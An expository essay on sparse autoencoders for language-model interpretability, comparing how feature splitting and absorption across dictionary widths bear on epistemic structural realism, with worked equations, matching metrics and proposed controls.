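# What persists when sparse autoencoders are made wider: feature splitting, absorption and structural realism

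## Sparse autoencoders and the structural realist's claim

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary model that rewrites a neural network's internal activity as a list of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers use SAEs to study language models because these units are often easier to name than the network's own neurons. Whoever trains an SAE chooses the length of the list, which affects both what the units represent and when they are active. In a longer list, some broad units are replaced by several narrower ones, while some general units remain but are inactive where a more specific unit activates instead.

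Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about a similar-looking pattern in the history of physics. When one theory replaces another, the things the old theory posited, such as an ether that carries light or a fluid of heat, often disappear, but the equations relating them tend to survive. Epistemic structural realism (ESR) is the view that science gives us knowledge of the relations among unobservable things but not of their nature. Whether relations likewise survive and units don't as SAEs get larger is mostly an empirical question, but stating it properly takes some background from both fields.

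### Activations, neurons and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of one), called the layer's activation vector, $a \in \mathbb{R}^n$. You can picture it as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space. In a layer of $n$ neurons, each coordinate is the activation of one neuron. The obvious way to interpret the layer would be to work out what each neuron responds to, one at a time.

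Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails. Anthropic's explainer *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are not rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 was used to write short explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, under 2 per cent.

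Researchers call neurons of this kind polysemantic. The usual explanation goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who built small models in which they could study the phenomenon completely. Their idea, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In the notation of a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions,

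$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input, $w_i$ is its direction, and the number of features $d$ exceeds the number of dimensions.

For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features as arrows of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, a reading along its own arrow gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference, and the plane's two coordinates then give all three values correctly. But if two features are active together, both with value 1, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

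(A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network could keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if the directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Either way the single neuron is the wrong thing to interpret.)

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) spells out the assumptions behind SAEs: networks compute a variety of features, each feature is a single direction in activation space, features combine by addition, and only a small subset is active at a time. If these assumptions hold, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activation vectors without knowing in advance what any direction means.

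An SAE attempts this in two steps, an encoder and a decoder. With $z$ for the activations of the SAE's own units, the equations in Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, are

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

The $W$s are matrices of weights, the $b$s are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The $m$ units are the SAE's latents. The encoder determines when latent $j$ fires and how strongly. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_j$, is the latent's decoder direction, which is what the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ when it is active. It helps to distinguish when a latent fires from what it adds, because the two can support different interpretations of what the latent represents.

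Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in its standard form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\,\right].$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations (their L1 norm) times a constant $\lambda$, so it is smaller when fewer latents fire and when they fire more weakly. Neither term measures what a latent means or whether it corresponds to a feature of the network. Researchers hope that latents that reconstruct the activations accurately and sparsely will also correspond to features, and they often find latents for specific tokens, grammatical structures or topics, but the correspondence remains a hypothesis about each latent.

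The size, or width, of the resulting dictionary is $m$, the number of latents. The experimenter chooses it before training, usually well above $n$. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0, and some SAEs set the number of active latents directly. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examine comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. This SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so fewer than one latent in 250 is active on a typical token.

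Width sets how many directions a dictionary contains, and L0 sets how many of them can be used to reconstruct any one input. L0 also affects how individual latents behave. When Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, the latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be usually right when they fired but to miss many cases. With a high L0, the latents caught more cases but also fired wrongly more often. If two dictionaries differ in both width and L0, differences between their latents may therefore come from L0 rather than width.

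### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent that fires on mathematical text. A wider SAE, trained on the same layer of the same network, may instead have one latent that fires on algebra and another that fires on geometry. This replacement of one latent by several more specific ones is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues do not treat splitting as a defect in itself. The finer latents are still easy to recognise, and whether one broad latent or several narrow ones are more useful depends on the task.

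Absorption is more troublesome. It arises where features form a hierarchy, which Chanin and colleagues define as the child feature never firing without the parent. For example, "is the word *short*" is a child of "starts with S". One would expect a good dictionary to have a latent for each feature, with both firing on "short".

In the Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks very much like a "starts with S" latent. It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead. Its decoder direction aligns with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction contains roughly the usual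 amount of "starts with S".

This is feature absorption, in which a general (parent) latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific (child) latent fires and carries the parent's direction. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. The reconstruction loses no information. But someone who labelled latent 6510 "starts with S" after reading a list of its typical activations, and relied on that label, would be wrong about "short" and couldn't tell from the label.

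Splitting and absorption damage the list of units in different ways. When a mathematics latent splits into algebra and geometry latents, pooling the two approximately recovers the original. An absorbed parent latent stays in the dictionary and mostly behaves as before, but it no longer fires on some of the inputs it used to fire on.

### Success and failure in the history of science

Scientific realists hold that the unobservable things in the best current theories, such as electrons, really exist and are roughly as the theories describe them. Their main argument, known as the no-miracles argument, is that nothing else explains why the theories work. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). A long run of correct predictions, some of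 them surprising, is what one would expect if a theory is approximately true, but looks like an enormous coincidence if it is nowhere near true.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered it by listing a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. His examples include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (the supposed fluid of heat) and the optical ether. The ether is especially awkward for realists because they can't dismiss it as pre-scientific. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid filling all of space. It led to the seemingly absurd prediction, later confirmed, that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre. Laudan notes that James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical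 entity in natural philosophy.

The record of past scientific theories supports two arguments. The better known, the pessimistic induction, is that many successful past theories posited things that do not exist, and present theories are no different in kind, so we should expect their central posits to turn out not to exist either. Some philosophers regard this as bad probabilistic reasoning. The second argument does not rely on induction. If a theory can succeed without its central terms referring to anything, as the ether theory did, then reference is not necessary for success, and the realist's explanation of success is not the only possible one.

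Some realists argue that abandoned scientific terms referred to real things. Stathis Psillos, for example, argues that Fresnel's term "ether" referred all along to what is now called the electromagnetic field. John Worrall thought that this missed the point. Fresnel described the ether as a solid, which is nothing like Maxwell's field. Even if both men were talking about the same thing, that would not make Fresnel's account of it approximately right.

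### Worrall's answer

In 1989 Worrall proposed a position that accepts the force of both the no-miracles argument and the historical record. His example was the change from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's.

When light in air strikes a sheet of glass, some of it reflects and some of it passes through at a changed angle. Fresnel found equations for how much does each. Let $i$ be the angle of the incoming ray and $r$ the angle of the refracted ray, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane in which the rays lie, the ratio of reflected to incoming amplitude is, apart from its sign,

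$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)} .$$

For light arriving at 45 degrees on glass with a refractive index of 1.5, $r$ is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30. Fresnel took the amplitude to be the size of a vibration in the ether, while in Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an oscillating electric field. Both theories use the same formula and get the same ratio. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) quotes Worrall's description of the equations as "newly interpreted but, as mathematical equations, entirely unchanged".

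Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, so his success was no miracle. Henri Poincaré had said much the same at the start of the twentieth century. He held that the equations express true relations, while words like "motion" or "electric current" only name the images that people put in place of the real objects, which stay hidden.

Worrall claimed that more survived than the theory's successful empirical content, but less than the full theory with its mechanisms. He needed both limits. If only correct predictions carried over, an antirealist who regards theories as instruments for calculation could accept the claim, and the success of those instruments would remain as puzzling as before. The whole theory can't have carried over, because the ether was abandoned. The lower limit is harder to satisfy. Stemeroff (2022) stresses that retained structure has to mark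 some sense in which the old and new theories accurately represent the same reality. Otherwise a critic can attribute the retention to scientific practice, since physicists have practical reasons to reuse mathematics that works.

Applying any of this outside optics requires a definition of "structure". Frigg and Votsis use the standard one from set theory, in which a structure is a set of objects together with relations on that set, and nothing matters about the objects except which of them stand in which relations. Three people of different heights and three books at different prices have the same structure, because "taller than" and "more expensive than" order their three objects in the same way. An equation also specifies a structure. Hooke's law for a spring, $F = -ks$, specifies the pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ with $y = -kx$, whether or not $x$ is interpreted as the stretch of a spring.

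Structure in this sense can survive even without equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Lavoisier's oxygen theory rejected phlogiston but kept the grouping that phlogiston was supposed to explain. Both theories class combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals (heating a metal until it turns to powder) as one kind of process, and both treat the smelting of ore as the reverse of it. This example is closer than Fresnel's to what one might hope to find in an SAE, where the candidates for structure are mostly groupings and overlaps.

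Frigg and Votsis set out the argument in premises. Only a theory's mathematical formulation and the empirical interpretation of its terms survive theory change. The formulation encodes the structure of whatever the theory is about. Survival is a reliable guide to approximate truth, and failure to survive to approximate falsity. It follows that we should believe the structural parts of theories. Philosophers have objected to each premise. Worrall himself conceded that equations rarely survive exactly and more often reappear as limiting cases of new ones, as Newton's do within general relativity.

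Epistemic structural realism holds that people can know only the relations science reveals, though there may well be objects with natures of their own behind them. Ontic structural realism, which James Ladyman distinguished from the epistemic kind and defended in 1998, is a claim about what exists. In its stronger forms, it holds that only structure exists.

### Dictionaries as rival descriptions

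SAEs of different widths, trained on the same layer of a network, give different descriptions of the same activations. In the analogy with physics, the activation vectors are the observable phenomena, the latents are the posited entities, and accurate reconstruction is the empirical success. Calling the descriptions "rivals" is a little strong, since a wider SAE doesn't replace a narrower one and is not always better, but they do differ on what the units are.

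Laudan found that a theory's success in physics is an uncertain guide to whether its terms refer, and the same is true of SAEs and their latents. Shi and colleagues observe that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. They also report a result that counts against a no-miracles argument for latents. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several such evaluations.

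Worrall's two limits carry over quite directly. If two dictionaries are alike only in reconstructing the activations well, they share only empirical content. If every latent in the narrow dictionary has a counterpart in the wide one, the entities have survived, and plain realism about latents would be enough. Epistemic structural realism fits only if many latents lack counterparts but relations among latents persist, such as which ones fire together, which have similar decoder directions, or which groups cover the same text.

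The relations between features are not guaranteed to persist. In the model's input, "short" always occurs with "starts with S", but in the dictionary, latent 1085 fires on "short" while latent 6510, the latent for "starts with S", does not. Absorption has altered the relation, leaving only an overlap between the two latents' decoder directions. Whether any relation survives in this case therefore depends on whether one looks at the latents' activations or their decoder directions.

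Persistence would not settle the structural realist's claim either. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers on neural network representations and interpretability by the structuralist position that each implied. Three implied structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs imposed to organise and predict, and none implied structural realism. This is limited evidence, because a single coder classified only five papers, none of them about SAEs. Still, idealism is a serious alternative interpretation of any relation that recurs across widths. Every SAE in such a series has the same kind of loss function, so a relation might recur because training produces it each time, whatever the network contains.

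That possibility becomes pressing only if something persists that needs explaining. If autoencoders of different widths give rival descriptions of one network, we first need to establish which parts of the description are retained as width increases.

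## How to test whether units or relations persist

To test what persists when an SAE is made wider, researchers need one rule for when latents in different SAEs count as the same, and another for when relations do. They use several such rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same SAEs.

### Matching latents

The commonest rule compares decoder directions. For a latent with direction $d_i$ in one SAE and a latent with direction $d'_j$ in another, the cosine similarity

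$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two latents match if their cosine exceeds a threshold, often 0.7. Random directions in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is hardly ever luck. It isn't identity either. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

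Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provide one argument for a threshold of 0.7 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. In GPT-2, latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. For two Gemma Scope SAEs they used 0.4, so a single threshold may be stricter for one model than for another.

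The other common rule is to run both SAEs on the same text and compute the Pearson correlation between the two latents' activations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The two rules can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct perfectly while containing a pair of latents that share a direction but never fire together, or a pair that always fire in proportion but have perpendicular directions. The rules can also disagree when a wider SAE splits a latent. In the paper's idealised model, the children keep the parent's direction exactly, and each fires on its own share of the parent's inputs. Every child then has a cosine of 1 with the parent, but its activation similarity is the square root of its share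 of the parent's squared activation. Unlike Pearson correlation, this similarity is calculated without subtracting the means, but the difference is small for latents that rarely fire. If the children have equal shares, two would each score 0.71 and just pass a threshold of 0.7, while four would each score 0.5 and fail.

A cosine test can also miss absorption. A "starts with S" latent that no longer fires on "short" may keep its direction, and it would then still pass the test, however many exceptions it had acquired. The reverse error is also possible, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If a child feature never occurs without its parent, an SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and compensate by firing the parent latent more strongly. Both latents still fire on the same inputs as before, but if the two directions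 were perpendicular and the SAE subtracts twice the parent's, the child's cosine with its old direction drops to 0.45.

Some latents have several candidates above the threshold. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if other latents are paired with the same one. One-to-one matching puts each latent in at most one pair. Peng and colleagues use two versions of one-to-one matching. A maximum matching has as many pairs as possible, while an exclusive matching keeps a pair only if neither latent has another candidate. They call a latent persistent if it has a match in every wider SAE.

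*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that many-to-one and one-to-one matching picked out nearly the same latents when the SAEs had equal widths. There is no reason to expect this when the widths differ. One-to-one matching between dictionaries of 4,096 and 131,072 latents leaves at least 97 per cent of the wide one unmatched, even if every wide latent is a fragment of a narrow one. A persistence rate is therefore usually a share of the *narrow* dictionary, and it can be high even when most of the wide dictionary is new.

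### A split in three dimensions

Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent with direction $p = (1, 0, 0)$, and a wider SAE has two latents in its place, $c_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. All three vectors have length 1, so their cosines equal their dot products. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ have a cosine of 0.8 with $p$, which passes the threshold of 0.7.

Under many-to-one matching, both children match the parent. A maximum one-to-one matching keeps an arbitrary one of the two pairs, so the parent counts as persistent and the other child looks new. An exclusive matching keeps neither pair because the parent has two candidates, so the parent looks lost.

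The children's cosine with each other is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$, so they aren't close to each other, although both are close to the parent. Their average is $(0.8, 0, 0)$, which points in the parent's direction. They differ along the second axis, where the parent has no component. The pair therefore contains the parent's direction and a distinction missing from the narrow SAE.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing choice by using optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the quantity is each latent's average squared activation, and the penalty is larger for moves between dissimilar latents. A parent can then send 60 per cent of this quantity to one child and 40 per cent to the other. In their model of absorption, the fraction that moves to the absorbing latent equals the fraction of squared activation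 that the parent has lost. This is an attractive way to treat both splitting and absorption, but the equality holds for a few latents in isolation, whereas in a full dictionary all the latents compete for the same counterparts. Their experiments also compare SAEs of equal width.

### Measuring relations

The simplest relation is nearness. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$. If descriptions A and B cover the same $n$ items, their neighbour overlap is

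$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right| .$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected neighbour overlap for unrelated descriptions is $k/(n-1)$. The paper's items are inputs to a model, but the formula works equally well for latents, with cosine as the measure of nearness. The choice of $k$ needs care because a fixed $k$ tests agreement at a much finer scale in a wider dictionary. Ten neighbours are 2 per cent of 512 latents but less than 0.01 per cent of 131,072. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes a reported collapse of neighbour overlap between vision and language models at least partly to this effect.

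For co-activation, the usual starting point is a count of how often two latents fire together. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both fire, $n_{00}$ the number on which neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers on which only the first or only the second does. The phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} ,$$

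which is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S and 20 of those are "short". If a latent for each property fires correctly, $\phi$ is 0.43. If the "short" latent absorbs the general one, the two never fire together and $\phi$ is −0.04.

Even in the correct case, where the rarer latent never fires without the more common one, $\phi$ is well below 1 because the two latents fire at different frequencies. As splitting makes latents rarer, $\phi$ can fall even when the same latents still contain each other's firings in the same way. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of times both latents fire together by the number of times the rarer one fires, would be 1 before absorption and 0 after it.

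The length of text used to count co-occurrence also matters. *The Geometry of Concepts* counts two latents as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens. Most blocks that contain "short" will also contain other words starting with S, so an absorbed pair would still appear to fire together. Blocks are reasonable for finding latents that share a topic, but they would hide absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) warns that raw counts mix latents that jointly represent one thing with latents for separate things that tend to appear in the same texts, and that latents firing almost everywhere dominate the counts.

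Subspace overlap compares two sets of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the $r$ main directions of one set of decoder vectors, then compute how much of the other set's variance those directions capture. In the three-vector example, the parent lies entirely within the plane of its children, while 64 per cent of the children's squared length lies along the parent. The measure is informative only for sets that occupy a small part of the space, because sixteen thousand latents in 768 dimensions will normally span all of it, whatever they represent.

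Other measures compare whole spaces. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different language models by activation correlation. In one of their tests, representational similarity analysis, they listed the distances between all pairs of decoder directions in each SAE and computed the rank correlation of the two lists. They left out matched latents that respond mainly to punctuation or padding, which raised the scores considerably, and matched latents with no keyword in common. Their scores therefore describe the best-matched part of each dictionary.

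Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two full tables of dot products. Gröger and colleagues show that its expected value for unrelated data grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. SAEs on the same layer have the same number of dimensions, but wider ones may supply more latents to compare, which would give raw CKA scores different chance levels at different widths.

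These measures also differ in strength. If all distances agree, so do all neighbour sets, but distances can change considerably while every item keeps its neighbours. A claim that the relations persist is therefore incomplete without specifying which relations and at what scale.

### Grouping latents of unequal dictionaries

If a structure is a set of objects with relations on it, two structures can be the same only if they have the same number of objects. Dictionaries of different widths have different numbers of features, so by this definition they never share a structure.

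Comparing only the latents that have one-to-one matches tests relations only where the units have survived, but the structural realist's claim is about cases where they have not. To test that claim, researchers have to coarse-grain the wide dictionary, which means grouping its latents into families and treating each family as one object. For example, a family could count as firing when any of its members fires, and its direction could be the average of its members' directions.

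Leask and colleagues link a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine exceeds the threshold, and treat each connected set of latents as a group. In the three-vector example, this groups both children with their parent. Clustering the wide dictionary on its own at 0.7 would separate the children, because their cosine is only 0.28, and any relation the parent had to other latents might then seem to have disappeared.

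Linking can also group too many latents together. Leask and colleagues describe a narrow SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes, and a wide one with nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". If the six narrow directions are perpendicular and each combination lies halfway between its two components, every combination has a cosine of 0.707 with both. A threshold of 0.7 then links all fifteen latents into one group, while a threshold of 0.75 links none of them.

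In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead build families from co-activation, using SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They keep only latents with reliable labels, count how often each pair activates together, and divide that count by the frequency of one of the two latents. They drop links below 0.1, reduce the rest to a tree of the strongest links, and repeat the process with the parents removed. Each step is defensible, but other choices were possible. Between 23 and 41 per cent of latents were in a family that met their standard, so comparing such families would leave out most of the dictionary.

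Grouping latents can create or hide agreement between dictionaries. If one assigns each wide latent to the narrow latent it most resembles and then averages each group, the averages will tend to lie near the narrow latents. The cosines between the averages will then resemble those between the narrow latents because of how the groups were chosen. With enough freedom in choosing groups, one can find almost any relation, a worry close to Newman's objection to structural realism. A fairer test forms the groups using one kind of evidence, such as decoder directions, and compares them using another, such as co-activation in held-out text. It also includes random groups of the same sizes and a range of thresholds.

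### Controls

The most basic control is to train a second SAE of the same width from a different random seed, because two SAEs that differ only in their starting weights can learn noticeably different latents. If 30 per cent of a narrow SAE's latents have no match in a wider SAE, but 25 per cent have no match in another SAE of the same width, most of the loss may have nothing to do with width. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and estimated, for each latent, the probability that a new run contains a match. These estimates are more useful than a single comparison because they show which latents were unreliable to begin with.

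Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they capture, without requiring sparsity. Peng and colleagues use it to check whether SAEs trained on different texts agree merely because the texts are statistically similar. PCA can also serve as a control for comparisons across widths. The first 512 components are also the first 512 of any longer list computed from the same data, so PCA passes the persistence test, yet nobody concludes from this that principal components are the network's features. Persistence across widths is therefore not sufficient evidence that units are real, and it needs support from agreement across seeds and datasets.

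Shuffling can show how high a score for shared relations would be by chance. Gröger and colleagues keep each description intact but shuffle which item in one corresponds to which in the other, recompute the score many times, and compare the real score with the results. For co-activation, one can shuffle each latent's activations across tokens independently, which preserves how often the latent fires but not which other latents it fires with. If researchers report the best score from many layers or thresholds, they must also take the best score across those same layers or thresholds in each shuffle, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

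The last control is an SAE trained on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to their emotions. SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models similarly yield latents with plausible explanations. If a relation persists across widths just as well in a random network, the text, the architecture or the SAE's training is enough to produce it, which would favour structural idealism. But a random network still passes on information about its input tokens, so a more demanding comparison randomises only some layers or uses a partly trained network.

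### What four positions predict

| Position | Latents | Relations | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism about units | Most recur in every wider SAE | Persist because the units do | Common latents that vanish for good |
| Epistemic structural realism | Many have no counterpart | Persist among the groups that replace lost latents | Relations that persist only where latents do |
| Instrumentalism | No commitment | None beyond what reconstruction requires | Further relations that persist only in trained networks |
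| Mixed view | A specifiable class persists | A specifiable class persists | No pattern that anyone could state beforehand |

Peng and colleagues give the most precise version of realism about units. They propose that a network's activations are sums of fixed "atomic" features, and that wider SAEs recover more of these, starting with the most common. If so, many latents in a small SAE should recur in all larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the latents for features common in both datasets. The riskiest prediction is that parent latents lost to splitting at intermediate widths should return at larger ones.

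Realism about units also predicts that relations persist, but latents can match across dictionaries even when the relations between them change. By the usual standard, with a cosine threshold of 0.7, two perpendicular latents in one dictionary can match two latents in another that both lie close to the diagonal between them. The cosine between the two latents is then 0 in the first dictionary and nearly 1 in the second.

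Instrumentalism is harder to test, because evidence can make it look needlessly cautious but can't refute it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task. Someone who follows that advice can find persistence useful without believing anything further about the network.

Almost any result would fit the mixed view that some units and some relations persist. The view becomes testable once researchers specify which ones. For example, frequent latents might recur individually, while rarer ones recur only as a shared subspace.

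## Theory and synthetic data: why wider dictionaries split and absorb

For data with known features, one can calculate which dictionaries have the lowest training loss and use this to make some predictions about which units and relations should persist. Researchers have also trained SAEs on such data, and the results don't always match the calculations.

### The cost of two active latents

Let $a$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $b$ the direction of its child, "is the word *short*". Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors and that each feature has value 1 when present. Since the child never occurs without the parent, the activation vector (ignoring all other features) is $0$, $a$ or $a+b$.

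A dictionary with one latent along $a$ and another along $b$ rebuilds $a+b$ by firing both at strength 1, so two latents are active and the L1 norm is 2. Now replace the second latent with one along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. This latent can rebuild the input alone:

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} = a+b .$$

One latent is active instead of two, and the L1 norm is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, and the other inputs cost the same as before. The absorbed dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any positive sparsity penalty, provided that the child sometimes occurs. (The directions need a fixed length for this comparison. Otherwise one could reduce the L1 norm for free by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.)

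Training can also get from one dictionary to the other in small steps. Shi and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which the child's latent points along $b+\delta a$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If the directions have length 1, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ on $a+b$, the child's fires at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total is

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 while the reconstruction stays perfect. As Shi and colleagues note, the argument covers one family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best dictionary of all absorbs.

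The parent's latent has to stay off when the child is present, although its decoder direction is still $a$. An encoder direction of $a-b$ achieves this, because its dot product is 1 with $a$ and 0 with $a+b$. This form of absorption therefore requires a latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ.

Suppose next that the child sometimes occurs alone. Latents along $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ cannot reconstruct $b$ exactly, because that would require a negative activation, and their best reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5. Adding a third latent along $b$ removes the error. A wider dictionary has room for all three, so it can make the same saving for features that often occur together, even without a hierarchy.

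### Two readings of splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and one on digits. The third fired most strongly on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't notice at first.

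"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. Many of these features lie in tight clusters, and a narrow dictionary covers each cluster with a few less specific directions. If so, the network already distinguished base64 letters, digits and encoded text, and the narrow SAE merged them. As evidence, the paper notes that finer latents promote different next words. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer latent for machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

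Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued instead that wider SAEs use their extra latents for combinations of features. The network might represent "the token is *the*", "the text is mathematical" and "the topic is topology" as three separate features in nearly perpendicular directions. The first two often occur together, so, by the arithmetic above, a latent for the pair reduces the penalty. A wider SAE has room for rarer combinations, such as all three together, so its latents become more specific even though the network has no finer features to find. A rare feature may get no latent, because latents for common combinations fill the dictionary.

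The two accounts are hard to distinguish by geometry. If Till's three features are perpendicular and equally strong, the latent for the pair has a cosine of 0.82 with the latent for all three, and the latents for two triples that share two features have a cosine of 0.67 with each other. These latents form a cluster around the broad one, as Anthropic's conjecture also predicts. The next-word evidence doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because a latent that includes the topology direction would promote topological words whether or not the network has a separate feature for "*the* in topology".

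Till proposed adding a penalty for decoder directions that are not perpendicular. If the network's features are close to perpendicular, the penalty should do little harm to reconstruction. A reader of the post tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. This mildly supports Till's account, but one quick experiment can't show which dictionary is closer to the network's own features.

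Splitting can also happen when there are no separate features to combine, because the objective can favour a larger dictionary even when the data have no finer structure to discover. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses data made by taking a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions, flipping its sign at random, and adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The data have only two clusters, but Shi and colleagues report that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. The case is extreme, because the noise has an average squared length of 100 and the signal only 4, so nearly all of what the dictionary has to reconstruct is noise.

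A single feature may also need more than one dimension. For example, language models represent days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. The L1 penalty for a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents is 1.41 if both fire, but 1 if the point has its own latent. This is the same reduction as in absorption, but without a parent or child feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that such a feature must split if reconstruction must be accurate and fewer latents are allowed to fire together than the feature has dimensions. It also shows that the L1 penalty favours additional directions even when the dictionary already contains a basis for the feature.

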